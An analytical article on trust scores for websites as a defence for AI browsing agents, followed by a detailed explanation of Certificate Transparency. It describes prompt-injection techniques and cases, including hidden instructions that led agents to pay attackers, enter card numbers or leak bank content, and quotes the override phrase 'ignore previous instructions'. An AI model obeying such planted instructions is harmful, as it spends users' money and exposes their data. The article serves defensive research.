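# Can trust propagation schemes protect browsing agents from malicious websites?

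## Browsing agents, malicious websites and trust scores

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by opening web pages and acting on them. It clicks links, fills in forms and sometimes makes payments. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are browsers with built-in agents, and Google has added one to Chrome. These agents all read text written by strangers, so the operator of a malicious page can deceive them about what is for sale or who runs the site, just as they could deceive a person. An attacker can also hijack an agent with text that it mistakes for instructions.

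One proposed defence is to give each website a trust score, a number meant to predict whether the site is safe to deal with. The agent would use the score to help decide what to read, do and disclose. Search engines, spam filters and file-sharing networks used similar scores long before AI agents existed. Whether they would protect browsing agents depends first on how the attacks work.

### How text on a page becomes an instruction

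Most browsing agents run in a loop. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), the agent starts each turn with an observation that contains the current state of the page, the user's task, the chat history and the addresses of the open tabs. It returns a browser action, such as a click, and the next observation includes the changed page.

The model receives the user's request and the page's content in the same input. Suppose a user asks for a cheap kettle, and a shop's page contains a sentence telling AI assistants to open the user's email before going on. The model receives both as text and has to work out which to follow. Developers use training and prompting to encourage models to prefer the user's instructions. Parker (2025), writing on behalf of Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes both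 measures but still calls the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable".

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to make an AI system follow instructions by placing them in content it reads. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) catalogues places to hide these instructions, such as HTML comments, labels intended for screen readers, and text that the page's styling pushes off the screen. The agent's software reads all of these, but a person looking at the page doesn't see them.

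In one test on a set of 280 web pages, hidden instructions changed models' summaries in 15 to 29 percent of cases, depending on the model. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents, simple handwritten injections partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of scenarios, though the agents completed the attacker's whole goal far less often.

A perfect filter for such text may be impossible in principle. In *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that no filter can always detect whether an input will make an agent depart from its intended behaviour. They base this on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. The theorem doesn't rule out filters that are right nearly all the time, but it is a reason to want some evidence from outside the page.

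### Hostile domains, hostile content and lawful steering

A hostile domain is one that the attacker runs, such as a fake shop or a phishing site. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two that the security company Zscaler found targeting agents. One posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and guided them through paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a look-alike address, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative version. The attackers had pushed both sites high in search results, so their ranking was not evidence that they were safe.

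Zscaler then ran its own agent against the two sites with 26 language models. Four of the models made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. None of the models accepted the fake when given the genuine site for comparison. This was one company's test of one look-alike, and most trust scores don't identify the genuine site. The result is still encouraging for anyone building a trust score, because the models lacked information about the site that they could not safely get from the site itself.

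Malicious text can also appear on a reputable domain with an honest operator, through a comment, a product listing, an advertisement or a break-in. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that summarizes a forum thread in which an attacker has hidden an instruction deep among the comments. The TRAP benchmark uses replicas of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork because those services have so many places where users can write. Almost any trust propagation scheme would give all six a high score. But a score for amazon.com as a whole provides no information about an individual review, so the larger the share of attacks that arrive this way, the less protection a site-level score can provide.

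Lawful sites can also steer agents to their own profit. Participants argued about this in November 2025 at a session on agentic browsing held by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards (W3C, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, 2025, draft minutes). One participant, with the handle mt_hates_irc, supposed that a user sets a price limit and a site nudges the agent towards a product that is modestly overpriced but still under the limit. A sales trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on every copy, because the copies share the same weaknesses, whereas people differ in their biases. Another participant, aaj, thought this was a separate and smaller problem, because a merchant who talks an agent into a more expensive sweater is less frightening than a merchant, or a stranger commenting on the merchant's site, who can read the user's email.

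The line between hostile domains and legitimate businesses is not sharp. A registered business that hides commands to agents in its pages is running a hostile domain. But a shop might only fill its pages with phrases like "the industry-standard solution", which Franklin and colleagues expect to bias a model's summary, and a safety record would not normally include that.

### Reading, acting and disclosing

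A trust score could determine whether an agent may read a site, act on it or disclose data to it. Reading puts the page's content into the model's input. Acting means clicking, typing or paying on the site. Disclosing means giving the site the user's data, such as a delivery address or the contents of another tab. Different tasks need different permissions. Checking a recipe on an unknown blog requires only reading, while ordering the ingredients requires all three. Chrome's design, as Parker describes it, already separates sites that the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, and allows data to flow only to the second group.

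Disclosure is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it can look like an ordinary step in a task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, worked through an example:

1. The user visits an attacker's page, which contains a frame showing a page from the user's bank.
2. The browser's same-origin policy, the rule that keeps different websites from reading each other's content, stops the attacker's page from seeing inside the frame.
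3. The user asks the agent to summarize the page. The agent can see both parts.
4. An injection on the attacker's page tells the agent to include the bank's content in the summary, and to type the summary into a form that submits itself.

They tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They carried out the full attack on Atlas in agent mode and found that three others met the preconditions for it if an injection succeeded. The attack also needs a bank page that lets other sites frame it and has loose cookie settings, which many banks would not allow. An agent without permission to disclose anything to the attacker's site would not have sent the summary there.

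Reading a page can also leak private data. An agent opens a page by requesting its address, and an injection can make the agent build an address that contains private data, which then reaches whoever runs the server. Chrome's designers therefore restrict the addresses the model generates to known public ones.

The danger comes from combining exposure to untrusted web content, access to private information, and the ability to act for the user, as W3C (2025) noted in its description of the November session. The same trust score can therefore justify different permissions at different times. An agent with no private data in its input and no logged-in accounts can reasonably read a site that it should avoid while the user's email is open in the next tab.

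### What a trust score is made of

*DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating reports written by research agents, already includes a simple trust score for domains. It first reduces every cited address to its root domain, such as nature.com. A language model then rates each domain from 1 to 10 on reputation and credibility. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, and social media platforms and unverified blogs get 1 to 3. The scale measures authority as a source, which is only loosely related to safety, since a careless blog may be harmless to visit and an attacker can break into a university's website.

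Models also have trouble judging sites of middling credibility, where a trust score would be most useful. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) generated artificial websites with credibility values between 0 and 1. In pilot experiments, models struggled to tell sites between 0.4 and 0.6 from those above and below, so the main tests left out sites in that range.

The alternative to asking a model is to compute the score from evidence, and four kinds recur:

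- Certificates let a browser check that it has reached the domain it asked for, and public logs show when an authority issued them.
- Domain records show how old a domain is, who registered it, where its pages sit, and whether anyone has caught it in past abuse.
- Links show which other sites chose to point to it.
- Pooled reports collect what earlier visitors, human or machine, experienced there.

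Links and reports make trust propagation possible, which means computing trust in unknown parties from the links, ratings or vouching of parties already trusted. The calculation starts from a seed set of parties that its designers trust. If a national library in the seed set links to a publisher, and the publisher links to a small data archive, the archive receives some trust even though nobody has inspected it. It usually receives less than the publisher, because most methods reduce trust with each step.

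Trust propagation schemes should not simply measure popularity. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) includes a test on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, in which a language model judged three comments from each of 5,000 active agents. The agents' average marks had almost no correlation with their upvotes (0.03) or their karma, which is their standing on the platform (0.02). The marks are one model's opinion, so the result shows that the measures differ but does not prove which is right. But the model also flagged 18 attempts at prompt injection, which upvotes were not designed to detect.

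### Reputation or fixed limits

Much of the recent work on reputation concerns agents that deal with other agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, study a system of public registries meant to help an agent judge a counterpart it has never met. *TrustFlow* (2026) spreads reputation through a network of agents in much the same way as PageRank, Google's original method for ranking pages, on the grounds that star ratings are easy to manipulate and do not carry trust from one party to the next. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that if a good reputation brings more work and looser supervision, an agent's owner has something to lose by cheating. An important difference with websites is that a single site may have thousands of authors, including some its owner does not know, whereas an agent's reputation comes from the jobs it has done.

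The best-known proposal for websites themselves is a single sentence in which Franklin and colleagues write that reputation systems "could be deployed" on the open web to score a domain's reliability from its history of hosting malicious content. They also suggest filters that assess a source's credibility before its content enters the agent's input. Their paper is mainly a catalogue of attacks, and they tested neither idea. *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026), a press summary from Security Boulevard, changed their "could" to "should". Cloaking, one of the attacks they catalogue, is a problem for the proposal because a server that detects an AI agent can send it a poisoned version of a page while showing everyone else a clean one, so an ordinary scanner would record nothing wrong.

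Shi and colleagues go further and call weighting by source reputation "essential". They point out that one store for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside tools, offers more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints, too many for a fixed list of approved ones. This shows that lists of tools are hard to maintain, but it doesn't show that reputation works. Lists of websites are probably hard to maintain too, since there are far more websites than tools.

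Their framework shows where a site's score would enter a decision. They divide trust by risk and compare the result with a lower and an upper threshold. Trust is a product of several terms between 0 and 1, one of which is the reliability of the data's source. Risk is the largest of three numbers, for the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how far the damage could spread. Take a site whose source term is 0.5, and set every other trust term to 1. If reading a public page carries a risk of 0.1, the ratio is 5 and the agent proceeds. If a card payment carries a risk of 0.9, the ratio is about 0.56, and the system blocks the payment if the lower threshold is 1. When the ratio falls between the two thresholds, the system asks the user. The framework has no way to set the source term for a particular website, because it ranks internal documents above the open internet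 but doesn't distinguish between sites on the open internet.

At the W3C session, aaj argued that protection should start with an "outer envelope" of fixed rules, because defences inside the model lead to an arms race that defenders would probably never win. The rules would set which sites the agent may act on for a given request, and where it may paste data or fill in passwords and card numbers. Softer defences would then deal with whatever the envelope still allows. A fixed rule holds even after an injection has succeeded, however reputable the site that carried it. For example, a trust score won't protect the user from a malicious comment on a reputable shop's page, because the shop deserves its high score, but the comment can't get at the user's email if email is outside the envelope for a shopping task.

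In reply, mt_hates_irc said that any envelope will contain outcomes the user does not want, such as the overpriced sweater, and that nobody had explained how to draw it. The first objection applies equally to trust scores, but a score might help with drawing the envelope. A user who asks for the cheapest kettle from any shop cannot list the shops in advance, so something has to decide which unfamiliar ones to admit. That decision cannot be left to the sites' own declarations. Franklin and colleagues suggest standards through which websites declare which content they intend for AI, but a developer at the W3C session pointed out that a publisher who dislikes crawlers would want to mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted.

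### How to judge a score

Any scheme for scoring websites has to be judged by which malicious sites it catches, how much it harms honest sites, and how hard it is for an attacker to defeat.

A trust propagation scheme's catch rate is the share of real attacks it would have stopped, counted separately for hostile domains and for hostile content on reputable domains. A scheme can do very well against hostile domains and still miss all the hostile content on reputable ones.

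The harm to honest sites is easy to underestimate because they vastly outnumber hostile ones. If 10 of 10,000 sites are hostile, a score that flags nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag about a hundred honest sites. Many of those will be small or new. Their owners may hardly notice if the agent only asks the user before paying, but if agents never open flagged pages, these sites lose every customer who shops through an agent.

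The attacker's costs must be compared with what the attack earns. The fake Python page charged $3 a time. If a passing score required an old domain with a clean record, costing, say, $300, the attacker would need a hundred payments to break even. If it required only a free certificate, the first payment would be profit. The attacker's profit also depends on how long the domain keeps its score once victims start to complain, since each extra day allows more payments to cover the $300.

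## How much malicious content a site-level score could catch

The share of malicious content a domain score can catch depends on how often attackers host it on their own sites rather than plant it on honest ones. Before 2026, the evidence on how often each happens was mostly anecdotal.

### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is the full server name in an address, so example.com and shop.example.com are different hosts. The search had three steps:

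1. They collected phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", from earlier research and incident reports. Swapping in synonyms gave them 3,963 search phrases.
2. They looked for these phrases in every page and in its HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. This produced 27,860 matches.
3. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and removed the tutorials, code samples and news articles that merely discuss injection. They accepted all matches in headers, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

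This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. A score that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the hosts in this sample would flag about 248,000 hosts by mistake and at most 285 correctly.

### Who wrote the injections

The researchers also sorted the injections by author:

| Author | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
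| A third party with a listing on the site, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user who left a comment or post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

A domain score admits or blocks a whole host at once, so the number of hosts affected is more relevant than the number of injections. It is also less favourable to domain scores. Operators wrote four in five of the injections and third parties wrote only 19 percent, but the third-party injections were spread over 106 of the 285 hosts, or 37 percent. The two percentages differ because an operator can copy a sentence onto every page of a site, while a commenter usually reaches only one or two pages. On one host, Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a different site.

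The operators' share also shrinks if we count only what a browsing agent is likely to read. Operators put 5,408 of their injections in HTTP headers, which an agent that works from the displayed page never receives. Third parties wrote 35 percent of the 6,667 injections outside the headers.

None of these figures accounts for how often agents would open the affected pages. The 106 third-party hosts include busy forums and job boards, so agents might visit them more often. If agents opened affected pages on each of these hosts ten times as often as on each of the 179 operator hosts, third-party injections would make up 1,060 of every 1,239 encounters, or 86 percent. The factor of ten is invented, since a crawl contains no traffic data, but it shows how much the third-party share could depend on traffic.

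### What the injections were for

An operator who writes an injection isn't necessarily an attacker. Khodayari and colleagues classified a larger set of 15,387 injections by purpose, allowing more than one purpose per injection. This set included extra cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. About 4,100 injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work. About 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling an AI that fills in job applications to include a telltale phrase. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13, on 10 hosts, were meant to extract secrets.

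The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly through instructions to output garbage such as random numbers. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but a site owner may use such an instruction only to keep scrapers away. One of these injections includes a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. A user who sends an agent to read that site is in little danger. A scheme that lowered the score of every site with an injection would therefore penalize many owners who only want to deter scrapers.

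Few of the injections worked on current models. The researchers tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarize the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8 percent of runs, partly because plain text removes the markup that would show the instruction was hidden. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it in 0.6 percent of runs.

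These rates probably understate the danger of a deliberate attack. About a quarter of the runs on raw server responses ended in an error, and some models avoided the injection only because the page was too long for them. None of the models had tools or a task that an attacker could exploit, and most of the injections were crude. In WASP, researchers wrote injections by hand to suit the agent's situation, and these partly succeeded far more often. The crawl is better evidence of where people put injections than of how much harm a competent attacker could do.

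### Popularity and persistence

Injections were less common on popular sites. Khodayari and colleagues compared the affected domains with Tranco, a public ranking of sites by popularity. The injection rate was low in the top 10,000 and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Injections were concentrated between ranks 100,000 and 1 million. Popularity is therefore some evidence that a site is free of injections, although attackers can manipulate popularity lists.

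The exceptions are a problem for a trust score, however. Job-listing, web-hosting, shopping and phone-service sites had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking, while banks and airlines had lower ones. Strangers write many of the listings on job boards and online marketplaces. Users are also likely to want an agent to act on these sites, for example by applying for a job or paying for something, so the agent can't just avoid them.

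Many injections stay up for a long time, which favours scores based on a site's record. The Internet Archive had copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of the affected pages, and 66 percent of those copies already contained an injection. The figure was 93 percent for copies from three months earlier. But these figures cover only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they leave out injections that appeared and vanished during the year. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, some because a listing had expired. A record that is a few months old may therefore be good evidence about an operator but poor evidence about a marketplace, where listings expire.

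### What the search missed

The search relied on known English phrases, so it missed new wordings, other languages and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and most social media. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

These gaps affect the split between operators and third parties in opposite directions. Strangers write nearly everything on social media, so including it would probably raise the third-party share. Cloaked pages, which the crawler would have missed, require control of the server, so including them would raise the operators' share. Text that an intruder adds to a page can also look like the operator's own. Because the sizes of these errors are unknown, the 37 percent is a rough starting point.

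### Injections that ask for money

In April 2026, Google published a scan of the same archive. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and traps for crawlers, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were mostly crude experiments by individual site owners.

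The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts or a breakdown by author, so the increase could come from a small number of sites, and the figure doesn't show whether domain scores would have caught them.

The security company Forcepoint reported more purposeful attacks in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Another was designed to steer agents to a donation link on Stripe, a payment service. Several domains used the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organized tools.

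The fake Python library and the fake DeBank, which Mascellino reported in July 2026, are the best cases for a domain score. The attacker controls every page of such a site, so one confirmed fraud justifies avoiding the whole site. The score must not depend on how the site describes itself, though. The fake DeBank used the real name with a .auction ending, and Zscaler found that its machine-readable data named the genuine debank.com as its publisher.

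The attacker behind the fake library had also prepared for losing a domain. Zscaler traced ten similar sites to one GitHub account, which had a separate repository linking to each site. A bad score for one site would have left the other nine in use, and an agent could have reached any of them from GitHub, which almost every scheme would trust.

A score built on complaints might also take a long time to fall when payments are small, because people are less likely to report a loss of a few dollars. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. But there is no proof that any agent outside Zscaler's tests paid. The attacker's wallet had received money, though not in the amount that the page requested.

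A hostile site can also behave well at first. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes fraud sites that give coding agents real help before exploiting the trust they have earned.

### A comparison with phishing

Since evidence on injections is thin, phishing offers a useful comparison. In its latest yearly count, the Cybercrime Information Center recorded 3.1 million domains reported for phishing. Attackers had registered 2.3 million of them, or 74 percent, for that purpose. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) also puts the share at about three quarters in recent years, and treats the remaining domains as legitimate ones that attackers compromised. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a lower figure, 65 percent, for phishing domains that end in .com.

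If attacks on agents came to resemble phishing, even a perfect detector of hostile domains would miss between a quarter and a third of the malicious sites. The share missed may be even higher for attacks on agents, because an injection can fit in a product review, while a phisher usually needs a whole page that looks like a bank's.

One domain can also host sites run by many different people. About a tenth of the 4.25 million phishing attacks that the Cybercrime Information Center counted used services that give each customer a name under a shared domain, such as pages.dev. Strutt and Piscitello point out that businesses tend to trust these shared domains and everything under them. With a single score for pages.dev, a scheme would either admit the phishers or block thousands of honest developers. Scoring each customer's name separately avoids this, but the scheme must identify which domains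 are shared, and each new customer starts without a record.

### Malicious links on popular platforms

An attack can also begin on a reputable site and finish on a hostile one. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) invented a luxury refrigerator and built a website for it with a form that asked for credit card details. They then wrote Reddit posts telling agents to complete the user's request on that website.

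The researchers tested Anthropic's Computer Use agent, which had the user's card number and address. The agent entered them in the website's form in 10 of 10 trials when it started from a Reddit post, but in 0 of 10 when the researchers gave it the link directly. Starting from similar posts, it downloaded and ran a file from a deliberately suspicious site in 10 of 10 trials, and emailed the user's parent to ask for money or card details in another 10 of 10.

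Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the link because it came from Reddit. They may be right, but the post also contained an instruction to follow the link, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the site. The same post on an unknown forum might have worked just as well. The results also come from a single agent in early 2025, because the company behind a second one, MultiOn, took it offline before the researchers could measure success rates.

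A domain score could have stopped the theft of the card details if the agent had checked it before disclosing them. The agent would still have read the Reddit post, because Reddit would have passed. But the researchers had only just set up the refrigerator website's domain, so the check would have found no record to justify disclosing the card number. Li and colleagues recommend a similar defense, with a list of approved domains and the user's confirmation before the agent visits a new one. The email attack is harder to stop at the last step, because the agent does the damage in the user's own Gmail account. The check would have to come before the agent reads the attacker's page.

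Later work shows that an attacker may not need a second site. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source agents that search the web and write reports. Between 17 and 23 percent of the addresses these agents retrieved were on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users post the content. The same pages came up for many different questions on a topic.

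The researchers simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words to the search result for one of these pages, praising something that doesn't exist. One example read, "For the best Mexican food near Austin, choose Sol Azteca for authentic cuisine." Depending on the agent, 22 to 37 percent of all reports mentioned the invented name. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so newer models may repeat such claims less often. The added sentence contains no command and looks like any other opinion, so a keyword search like the one Khodayari and colleagues used would not find it.

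A domain score can only deal with this by blocking the whole platform. The researchers tried that on one of the agents, blocking eight platforms. The average number of addresses retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, while a model's rating of the reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. This suggests that blocking does little harm to the reports, but the rating mostly reflects how well the agent's model writes. It would hardly change if the reports lost first-hand experience, which is what someone asking about the reliability of a vacuum cleaner usually wants.

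### Scoring a domain, a page or part of a page

Scoring units smaller than a domain, such as pages, would help with some of these attacks. The injections in third-party listings were on 2,058 pages but only 25 hosts. A listing usually has its own page and a single author, so a bad job advertisement could lower its own page's score without affecting the rest of the job board.

Comments are different because they share a page with other people's writing. A low score for the page would also penalize an honest article above the comments, and a high score could be out of date as soon as someone posts again. A scheme could instead treat the comment section separately from the article. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough to mark all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, assuming the site owner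 is honest. A domain score might help decide where that assumption is safe.

Smaller units, however, come with less evidence. A domain has a registration date, certificates and links from other sites, but a listing posted this morning has almost nothing. For part of a page, the only evidence may be whether the owner or a stranger controls the text. That doesn't show whether the text is malicious, but it is still useful for limiting what the text can make an agent do.

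| Case | Score per domain | Score per page | Score per page region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker runs the site, as with the fake DeBank | Can catch it, if the domain has a bad record or lacks a good one | Can catch known pages, but the attacker can add more | Adds little, because the attacker controls every region |
| A post on a reputable site links to a hostile site, as in the tests by Li and colleagues | Passes the post, but can catch the hostile site if the agent checks again | Can catch the post once someone has reported it | Can mark the post as a stranger's text before anyone reports it |
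| A listing or comment on a reputable site contains the whole attack | Misses it, unless the agent avoids the entire site | Can catch a reported listing, but suits comments poorly | Can mark the text as a stranger's, but can't tell whether it is true |

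## Identifying the site: certificates and Certificate Transparency

A trust score for example.com is useful only if the agent is connected to the real example.com. On an unencrypted connection, anyone who controls part of the network between the agent and the site can impersonate the site, and the agent would then apply the real site's score to the impostor. Certificates usually prevent this, and the public logs that list them also contain evidence that a scoring scheme could use.

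### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a signed file that links a domain name to a cryptographic key. A web server sends its certificate at the start of every HTTPS connection and proves that it holds the matching secret key. An organization called a certificate authority issues the certificate. For a domain-validated certificate, the most common kind, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the name:

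1. The applicant requests a certificate for a name such as example.com.
2. The authority replies with a challenge, usually a random value that the applicant must publish on the site or in the domain's records.
3. The authority looks for the value from several places on the internet, so that an attacker who diverts traffic in one region can't pass. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, planned to check from seven places from November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026).
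4. If enough of the checks succeed, the authority signs the certificate.

A certificate authority signs a site's certificate with an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed with a root certificate that ships with the browser. To check the site's certificate, the browser follows this chain up until it reaches a root it trusts (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*).

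Portnoy and Warren (2026) write in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that HTTPS lets you know that you really are on your bank's website. That is true if you already know the bank's address. Whoever registered debank.auction, a look-alike that Zscaler found, controlled that name, so they could get a certificate for it as easily as DeBank could for debank.com. Such a certificate would prove that an agent had reached debank.auction, but not who owned the site or whether they were honest.

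The security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on about 84 percent of the phishing sites it examined in late 2020. Certificates are still free and issued automatically, so there is little reason to expect a lower share today. A valid certificate should therefore add nothing to a site's trust score. A missing certificate is a better warning sign, although *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) found that agents often send passwords over unencrypted connections anyway.

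### DigiNotar and misissued certificates

Any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any name, so a failure at any of them can affect every website. Chrome's program includes authorities with 43 owners, by Hurst's count.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued fraudulent certificates for google.com and other names. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The victims had typed the right address, and their browsers accepted the certificate because its chain ended in a trusted root. A trust score for google.com would not have protected them, because the real site deserved a high score.

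Google had no routine way to learn that another company had issued a certificate in its name. Work on a remedy began that year, and Google engineers submitted a draft standard in 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*. The plan was to record every certificate in public, append-only logs so that domain owners could spot certificates they hadn't requested.

### How a certificate gets into the logs

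Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original protocol, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, revised it. The main steps are the same in both:

1. **Submission.** Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it, called a precertificate, to one or more logs. It includes the chain up to a root that the log accepts, which keeps out spam and shows which authority is responsible.
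2. **Signed timestamp.** The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
3. **Issuance.** The authority puts the timestamp in the finished certificate.
4. **Browser enforcement.** The browser checks the log's signature on the timestamp. Under the 2013 protocol it must reject a certificate without a valid one. Browsers can also demand timestamps from several logs, so that a dishonest authority would need more than one dishonest log to help it.
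5. **Merging.** The log adds the certificate to its records and signs a new summary of everything it contains.
6. **Monitoring.** Programs called monitors download each new entry and look for particular names. A bank that finds a certificate it didn't request can ask the authority to revoke it.

This procedure doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate. It only makes the certificate visible, so someone still has to watch the logs. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues calculate that an attacker could use a misissued certificate for up to twice the merge delay before it appeared in the log. That is two days with the 24-hour merge delay that was usual for older logs, and two minutes for the newest logs. The site's owner then needs more time to notice the certificate and get it revoked.

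### How a log proves what it contains

A log with a billion certificates uses a Merkle tree to prove that it includes a particular one without sending the rest. The tree is built from hashes, which are short fingerprints that a hash function computes from data of any length. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The 2013 protocol uses the hash function SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long.

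The log first hashes each entry. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

- the hash of an entry is H(0x00 ‖ entry)
- the hash of a pair is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

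Both documents use an example with seven entries, d0 to d6, whose hashes are a, b, c, d, e, f and j. Pairing gives g from a and b, h from c and d, and i from e and f. Then k comes from g and h, l comes from i and j, and the root comes from k and l. To prove that d3 is in the log, the log sends an inclusion proof with just three hashes: c, g and l. The person checking it does the rest:

1. Hash d3 to get d.
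2. Combine c and d to get h.
3. Combine g and h to get k.
4. Combine k and l to get the root, and compare it with the root that the log signed.

If d3 were missing or altered, the result would not match.

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree. A tree of a billion certificates has 30 levels, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, so the proof takes up 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Rebuilding the root without a proof would require a billion hashes, or 32 gigabytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. *Certificate Transparency Search*, from the search service ctlogs.dev, counts 127.4 billion entries across all public logs. If they were all in one log, a proof would need 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes.

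A log must also prove that it hasn't removed or changed old entries. Suppose an auditor saved the root, k, when the example log had four entries. Once the log has seven entries, it sends a consistency proof containing only l. The auditor combines k and l to get the new root, which shows that the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes need a few more hashes. Going from three entries to seven takes c, d, g and l, because the auditor has to rebuild the old root from g and c before calculating the new one. For a log with a billion entries, the proof never exceeds 31 hashes.

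These proofs work only if everyone sees the same root. A dishonest log could show one tree to a victim and another to the bank's monitor, and each tree would pass every check on its own. In the 2013 protocol, Laurie and colleagues wrote that people could detect this efficiently by comparing roots, so nobody would have to trust the logs blindly. But version 2.0 includes no method for comparing roots and concludes that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

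Privacy is another obstacle, because a browser that requests an inclusion proof from a log reveals which site its user is visiting. Browsers can more easily check the timestamp and leave the proofs to monitors. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Google's monitor for Chrome, which checks that logs include the certificates they issued timestamps for, that their trees stay consistent, and that they are available 99 percent of the time.

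### The logs in 2026

Certificate Transparency now covers nearly the whole public web. ctlogs.dev lists 84 active logs and 30.1 billion certificates. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Chrome's rules required authorities to start logging every certificate, including test certificates, by June 15, 2026. But Feisty Duck, a security publisher, found that only five organizations operated the logs that recorded most certificates.

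Many logs have moved to a newer design, called static logs, that stores the tree as ordinary files. Chrome requires these logs to add certificates within one minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs by the end of February 2026. MerkleMap objects in *Static Certificate Transparency* that a client can no longer send a static log the hash of a certificate and get a proof back. MerkleMap has an interest here because its search service depends on reading the logs, but this limitation also matters to anyone who wants an agent to check proofs for itself.

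The new logs seem to fail fairly gracefully. In August 2026, a surge of submissions overloaded the Tuscolo log for half an hour, and it turned most new certificates away. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that the log still added, within the promised minute, every certificate it had accepted. Certificate authorities can send certificates to other logs during such a failure.

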